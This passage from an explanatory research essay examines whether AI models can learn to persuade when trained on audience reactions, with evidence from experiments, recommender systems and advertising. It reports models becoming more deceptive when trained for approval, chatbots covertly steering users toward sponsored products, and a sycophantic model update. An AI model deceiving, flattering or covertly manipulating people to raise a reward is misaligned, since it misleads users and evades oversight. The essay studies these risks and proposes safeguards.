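| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
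| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behavior | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates went up, despite instructions to the models to stay truthful. The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase on social media, which amounts to about three more posts with disinformation in every hundred. But Llama's social media posts became more popular with the audience even though its rate of disinformation there fell.

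Most of the changes are small enough to need replication. If each rate covers one message for each of the 1,024 test items, Qwen misrepresented about 9 products before training and 13 after. By a rough calculation on that assumption, only the increase in Qwen's social media disinformation is clearly larger than chance would produce. Qwen's sales pitches won just 50.5% of comparisons after training, which is very weak evidence that it gained sales by becoming less honest. The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it is by pairing the 6.3-point gain in sales from one training method with the 14.0% rise in deception from the other.

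In one check of whether the gains were real, people compared pairs of sales pitches and preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Simulated approval therefore carried over to human readers to some extent. But nobody bought anything, and the study did not measure lasting effects, since simulated voters have no opinions between messages.

### What prompting alone can do, and how long it lasts

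Some of the strongest evidence that language models can persuade people comes from models that were not trained to do so. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) told commercial models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, to argue with facts. In the main experiments, British participants discussed a policy in writing with either a model or a person, without being told which. The table shows how much the human persuaders changed participants' opinions, compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and how much more the AI changed them.

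| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the issues, had paid time to prepare, and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was not statistically significant.

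The AI's advantage depended on writing long messages quickly. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write messages of about 55 words and wait as long as a person would, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12.

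Accuracy again made little difference to the audience. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims. A reward based on such people's opinions would therefore do little to encourage accuracy.

In a further experiment, participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, Claude raised donations by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. The experiment measured real donations, though of at most £1.

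In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again. Among the 2,782 who answered questions about policies five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The researchers hadn't registered the follow-up in advance, but in the policy experiments, people who had talked to the AI returned at a similar rate to those who had talked to humans.

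A 1.9-point effect from a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes could still matter if people talked to such a system every week and the effects added up. But the effects might level off after a few conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave that question for later research, and the single-session YouTube experiments didn't answer it either. Participants in the chatbot study were also paid, and people may not choose to spend 14 minutes arguing with a chatbot about policy in their own time.

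The researchers have published only 24 example conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the work, doesn't allow them to share the rest because the conversations contain personal data and because transcripts marked with how much each person's opinion changed could be used to train persuasion models.

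## Does the recommender record show that persuasion can be trained without a judge of quality?

Recommenders show that software can learn to steer attention without any way of judging content. Most feed experiments found little or no effect on attitudes, so recommenders are not evidence that software can learn to change beliefs. The evidence for belief change comes from language models, and it varies with the outcome being influenced. Developers can train a model on choices people make during a conversation or opinions they report just after it. Votes, later purchases and lasting beliefs give a much weaker training signal.

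### The argument and its critics

The argument has four premises:

1. Recommenders learned to steer attention with no means of judging content.
2. Persuasion also leaves traces that a company can measure, such as survey answers, clicks, donations and purchases.
3. A system can therefore learn to persuade without a verifier, meaning a procedure that checks whether an answer is right, as automated tests do for computer code.
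4. What it learns will follow the measure, not the intention behind it.

Several researchers have argued for parts of this. In their paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues wrote that a system has an incentive for any behavior that raises its training reward, and used recommenders as an example. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) described how Meta trained a language model on clicks. They wrote that the method suits any task with a concrete performance metric, and suggested public campaigns on vaccination as a possible use.

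The best reasons to doubt that persuasion can be trained without a judge of quality come from research on advertising, most of it older than today's chatbots. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, found that large companies usually can't tell whether an advertising campaign made money. A company can't train on an outcome it can't measure. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, found that political ads had similarly small effects whatever their message. If messages hardly differ in their effects, training can gain little by selecting among them.

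### What recommenders did without a judge

YouTube's watch-time objective, which took no account of accuracy, supports the first premise. But people were still judging the videos, because creators decided what was worth making and viewers decided when to stop watching. A model can recommend a good video about fixing a tap by learning who will watch it, without learning anything about taps. YouTube had to hire people to judge accuracy.

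### Choosing a message and writing one

A recommender can show only existing content, whereas a language model can write a new argument for each person, answer their objections and try again. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared a chatbot with a search page in experiments where 2,012 frequent readers of e-books each used one or the other to pick a book from a Kindle catalog. The researchers chose a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so a person picking blindly would take one about 20% of the time.

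The last column shows the share of correct answers participants gave when the researchers asked which books the system had favored. People who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who picked one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranks them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot lists them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argues for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
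| Chatbot argues for them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argues for them, with instructions to be subtle | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving sponsored books up the list made little difference, and the gap between 22.4% and 26.8% was not significant. Having the chatbots argue for them nearly tripled the rate. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so on average the chatbots were not arguing for better books. The five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave similar results. They were told to persuade but had no special training for it.

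The comparison probably understates what a real recommender can do, because the search page didn't rank sponsored books by each person's predicted interest. The stakes were also low, since only 30% to 39% of participants kept their book when offered $1 instead. That share didn't differ significantly between any two conditions, so although the chatbots changed which book people chose, there was no clear sign that they made people want a book more.

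### How many people does it take to see an effect?

To learn from an outcome, a system needs enough cases for the effect of a message to stand out from everything else that influences people. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives a widely used rule for the number of people needed in each of two groups:

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. With this many people, a test has an 80% chance (its "power") of finding a real difference of size δ at the usual 5% significance level. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, σ² is p(1 − p).

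Suppose a message raises the share of people who do something from 5.0% to 5.1%. Then σ² is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and δ is 0.001, so n = 16 × 0.0475 / 0.000001 = 760,000 people per group. This is a relative increase of 2%, which is realistic for advertisers. *Designing Experiments to Measure Incrementality on Facebook* (2018) plans tests for relative increases of 1% to 10% in a purchase rate of 5%.

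If a conversation moves people by 10 points on an attitude scale with an SD of 30, then n = 16 × 900 / 100 = 144 people per group.

The table applies the same rule to other outcomes. The attitude rows assume an SD of 30.

| Outcome | Difference | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a sponsored book after a chatbot argues for it | 22.4% to 61.2% | 22 |
| Attitude after a conversation | 10 points | 144 |
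| The same attitude a month later, if 40% of the effect remains | 4 points | 900 |
| Attitude after talking to one of two persuasive chatbots | 2.3 points | 2,700 |
| Intention to vote for a candidate after one ad | 0.7 percentage points | 82,000 |
| Store purchases after an ad campaign | $0.35, with an SD of $75 | 735,000 |

Behavior can be easier to train on than attitudes. Of the outcomes in the table, book choice needs the fewest people, because the chatbot had a large effect on a choice that people made during the conversation. Rare outcomes are difficult to train on. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Variance and significance in large-scale online services* (2016) describes outcomes as "information-poor" if their SD is large compared with their mean. Detecting a 2% increase in the purchase rate takes about 40 million people per group if one person in 1,000 buys something, compared with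 760,000 if one in 20 does.

It is also harder to improve a persuasive model than to show that it persuades. A developer needs to know which of two replies works better, and the difference between two good replies is smaller than the difference between a good reply and no reply. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. The 2.3-point row roughly matches the gain from reply selection in Meta's open models, and detecting an effect of that size takes about 19 times as many people as detecting a 10-point effect.

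However, these figures are for comparing two fixed messages, and a developer doesn't need that many people for every message it trains on. A reward model can learn patterns across thousands of messages, even if the evidence on each is too weak to support a conclusion alone. The reward model in the persuasion experiments learned from about 56,000 conversations. But noise still makes every example less informative. By this rule, one person's answer on the attitude scale provides about as much information as the purchases of 5,100 people.

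Delayed feedback adds to the problem. A click arrives within seconds and a survey answer within minutes, but a purchase may take weeks and an election may be years away. A company training on votes would get only one round of feedback per election, and even then it wouldn't see how any individual voted, because ballots are secret.

### What advertisers can and can't measure

Lewis and Rao analyzed 25 randomized advertising experiments with large American retailers and financial companies, which had spent $2.8 million on the ads. A typical campaign cost $0.14 per person. With a profit margin of 50%, it had to raise sales by $0.28 per person to break even and by $0.35 to earn a 25% return. Average sales were $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75 because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot.

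Detecting any effect of the ads takes the 735,000 people per group shown in the table. Telling a 25% return from breaking even means detecting a difference of $0.07, which takes about 18 million per group. Only three of the 25 experiments were large enough to distinguish a 50% return from none, and none could reliably distinguish a 10% return from none. Lewis and Rao's published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), reported that the typical confidence interval was more than 100 percentage points wide. They argued that companies therefore face little "selective pressure" on how much they spend on ads, and found that similar companies spent very different amounts.

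Companies can't avoid the problem by studying past purchases instead of running an experiment. Lewis and Rao describe an ad that pays for itself if it wins over one viewer in 6,000. If advertisers aim it at people who were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy, that existing difference is 600 times the ad's effect. A model trained on such records would learn to identify likely buyers without learning what persuades them.

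The industry's answer was to measure something more common. Lewis, Rao and Reiley, in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, name clicks as the leading example of the new online metrics. Meta made the same substitution when it trained AdLlama, the language model that Jiang and colleagues describe. AdLlama rewrites advertisers' text. Advertisers had often tested several texts with the same picture and audience, so Meta could tell which text got more clicks and train a reward model to predict the winner. It then used reinforcement learning to maximize:

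predicted click performance − β × drift from the original model − α × length

β and α are weights. The length term is there because the model tended to write ads that were too long. Nothing in the formula measures whether an ad is accurate or whether anyone buys the product. A footnote in the paper acknowledges that clicks stand in for purchases, the "true goal", because purchases are too rare and noisy.

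Detecting a change in purchases takes far more views than detecting a change in clicks. In a ten-week test with 34,849 advertisers, AdLlama raised the click rate to about 3.3%, from about 3.1% with a model trained to imitate good ads. Detecting that rise takes about 120,000 views per version. If 2% of the people who click go on to buy, detecting the same relative rise in purchases takes about 6.2 million views per version.

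AdLlama is the clearest evidence for the argument outside the laboratory. A company trained a model to write text that changes what people do, using only their reactions, and real users clicked more. The estimated gain was 6.7%, but its size is uncertain (95% confidence interval about 0.7% to 13%). Advertisers also had to approve each text before it ran, so a person could still reject a bad one. Clicks are closer to a measure of attention than of belief, and the test didn't measure whether people bought more or thought better of the products.

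### Do messages differ enough to select among?

Political advertising tests the second premise in another way. Coppock and colleagues showed 49 ads from the 2016 US presidential race to 34,000 people in 59 experiments, and surveyed them immediately afterwards. The ads moved opinions of the candidates by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and voting intentions by a statistically insignificant 0.7 percentage points. Effects were similar for attack ads and positive ones, and for Democrats and Republicans.

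A few experiments seemed to find much larger effects, but each week's experiment had only 1,000 or 2,000 people, so chance alone could produce such outliers. The largest increase was 0.43 points, according to *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, which corrected eight errors without changing any conclusion. A system that kept whichever ad scored best would often keep one that had scored well by chance.

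Still, selecting better ads might increase persuasion. The study estimates that effects vary between experiments with a standard deviation of 0.07 points. If that variation is real, an ad one standard deviation better than average would have an effect of 0.12 points, more than twice the average of 0.05. However, the variation was not statistically distinguishable from chance. Professionals also made the ads and may already have discarded the weak ones.

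Campaigns seem to think the differences are worth finding. Hewitt et al. (2024) obtained an archive of randomized survey experiments that campaigns had run on their own ads through Swayable, a testing company. The archive covers candidates in 20 of the 36 closest US House races in 2022 and in every toss-up Senate race in 2020 and 2022. People wrote the messages, but campaigns were already choosing among them by their measured effect on opinions.

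Actual votes are a much poorer training signal. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested ads with more than 1.1 million impressions in a field experiment, but they could measure the result only as the Democratic vote share in each precinct, and the effect was small. One number per precinct is enough to evaluate a campaign but very little to train a model on.

### Why a chatbot may escape the advertisers' problem

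Lewis and Rao's results apply to cheap ads that most people barely notice. Conversations differ in several ways that matter for training.

Conversations with chatbots have larger effects than ads and produce more information. An ad gets a click or nothing, while a person talking to a chatbot raises objections, asks questions and may agree or refuse on the spot. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes games in which 16,000 people had a reason to keep information from AI conversation partners. The models were better than humans at extracting it. The transcript of such a game shows whether the attempt succeeded, so a developer would not need a survey to find out.

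Developers can generate as many reactions from simulated audiences as their computing budget allows. A simulated reader can also judge two messages from the same starting state, which a real person can't do after reading one of them. El and Zou's gains partly carried over to human readers. But a model trained this way learns what persuades the simulator, and nobody has shown that simulated readers can predict people's opinions months later or purchases that take weeks.

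A widely used assistant also has the scale of a platform. Two groups of 760,000 would be 0.3% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, and the 37 million people needed to distinguish a 25% return from breaking even would be about 7%. The company can vary the assistant's replies at random, which avoids the bias in records of past purchases. It still has to see the outcome, which is easy if people shop inside the chat. Salvi and colleagues report that AI companies and online stores are building systems for this.

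The effort persuasion takes may also matter. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) treats persuasion as a mathematical problem to explain why it takes people so much work. If much of that work lies in finding the right message, software that can write and test thousands has an advantage over a copywriter who can try ten.

These replies make the third premise plausible for immediate outcomes. The persuasion experiments confirm it for one such outcome, opinion change, because choosing chatbot replies by their predicted effect moved opinions further. But this selection added little to the persuasiveness of commercial models, so general ability and instructions still explain more of how persuasive chatbots are than training on outcomes does.

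### What this means for skills that are hard to check

Persuasion succeeds when a listener reacts, and a developer can record the reaction. That makes it an exception to the slow progress some people hope for in skills that no automatic test can check, such as ethics or political judgment, even as AI advances quickly in mathematics and programming. Asking people whether an argument changed their minds takes one survey question. Checking whether the argument is correct may take an expert several days, and in philosophy the experts may not agree on what counts as correct. Training could therefore make models better at winning arguments about ethics without improving their ethical judgment.

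The hope is more reasonable for the skill of judging quality, which YouTube's recommender never acquired from engagement data, and for influence that takes a long time to appear. A company can't easily train a model to change how people vote next year. It can train one to change what they say today and hope the effect lasts, but in the follow-ups to the persuasion experiments, most of the effect had faded within months. A reward based on immediate answers doesn't favor a lasting argument over one people soon forget.

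### Which safeguards carry over from platforms?

Platforms often keep a holdout group, a random set of users who don't get a new feature for months. An AI company that trains a model on approval, engagement or persuasion could likewise keep a random set of users on a version trained without that reward. To detect a 1-point difference on an attitude scale with a standard deviation of 30, it would need about 14,400 people per group, a small share of a large assistant's users. The comparison is useful only if the company measures something outside the reward. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update failed as a check because it relied on users' approval. Holdouts, like the feed experiments, miss effects that spread from one group to the other.

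Delayed surveys can show whether an influence lasted and whether people approve of it. If a 10-point effect shrinks to 4 points in a month, detecting the remaining effect takes 900 answers per group, or 4,500 invitations per group if one person in five replies. Salvi and colleagues tried a version without the delay, telling participants which books had been sponsored and letting them choose again between the book and $1. The share who chose the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups where the chatbot had argued for sponsored books, and by 1.2 points (not significant) in the search group. Most people who had first chosen the book chose it again, but some regretted a choice they had been happy with a few minutes earlier.

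Labels, which platforms use to mark advertisements as sponsored, carry over less well to chatbots. In the book experiment, a warning and labels reduced the rate only from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not a significant change. People can learn from a label that a company paid for a recommendation, but the label doesn't help them work out which of the chatbot's reasons they would have heard without the payment.

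Outside audits are harder with chatbots than with feeds. An auditor can compare the posts in a feed with a chronological list, but a chatbot writes something new each time, and there is no neutral conversation to compare it with. An auditor can still use automated test users to ask the same question thousands of times and count which products or opinions the replies favor, but the counts don't show whether a pattern comes from a sponsor, a training reward or the quality of the products. Salvi and colleagues write that auditing is difficult without access to a system's objectives, constraints and logs. An auditor with that access could check what the reward model scores highly, for example by giving it pairs of replies that differ only in whether a claim is true.
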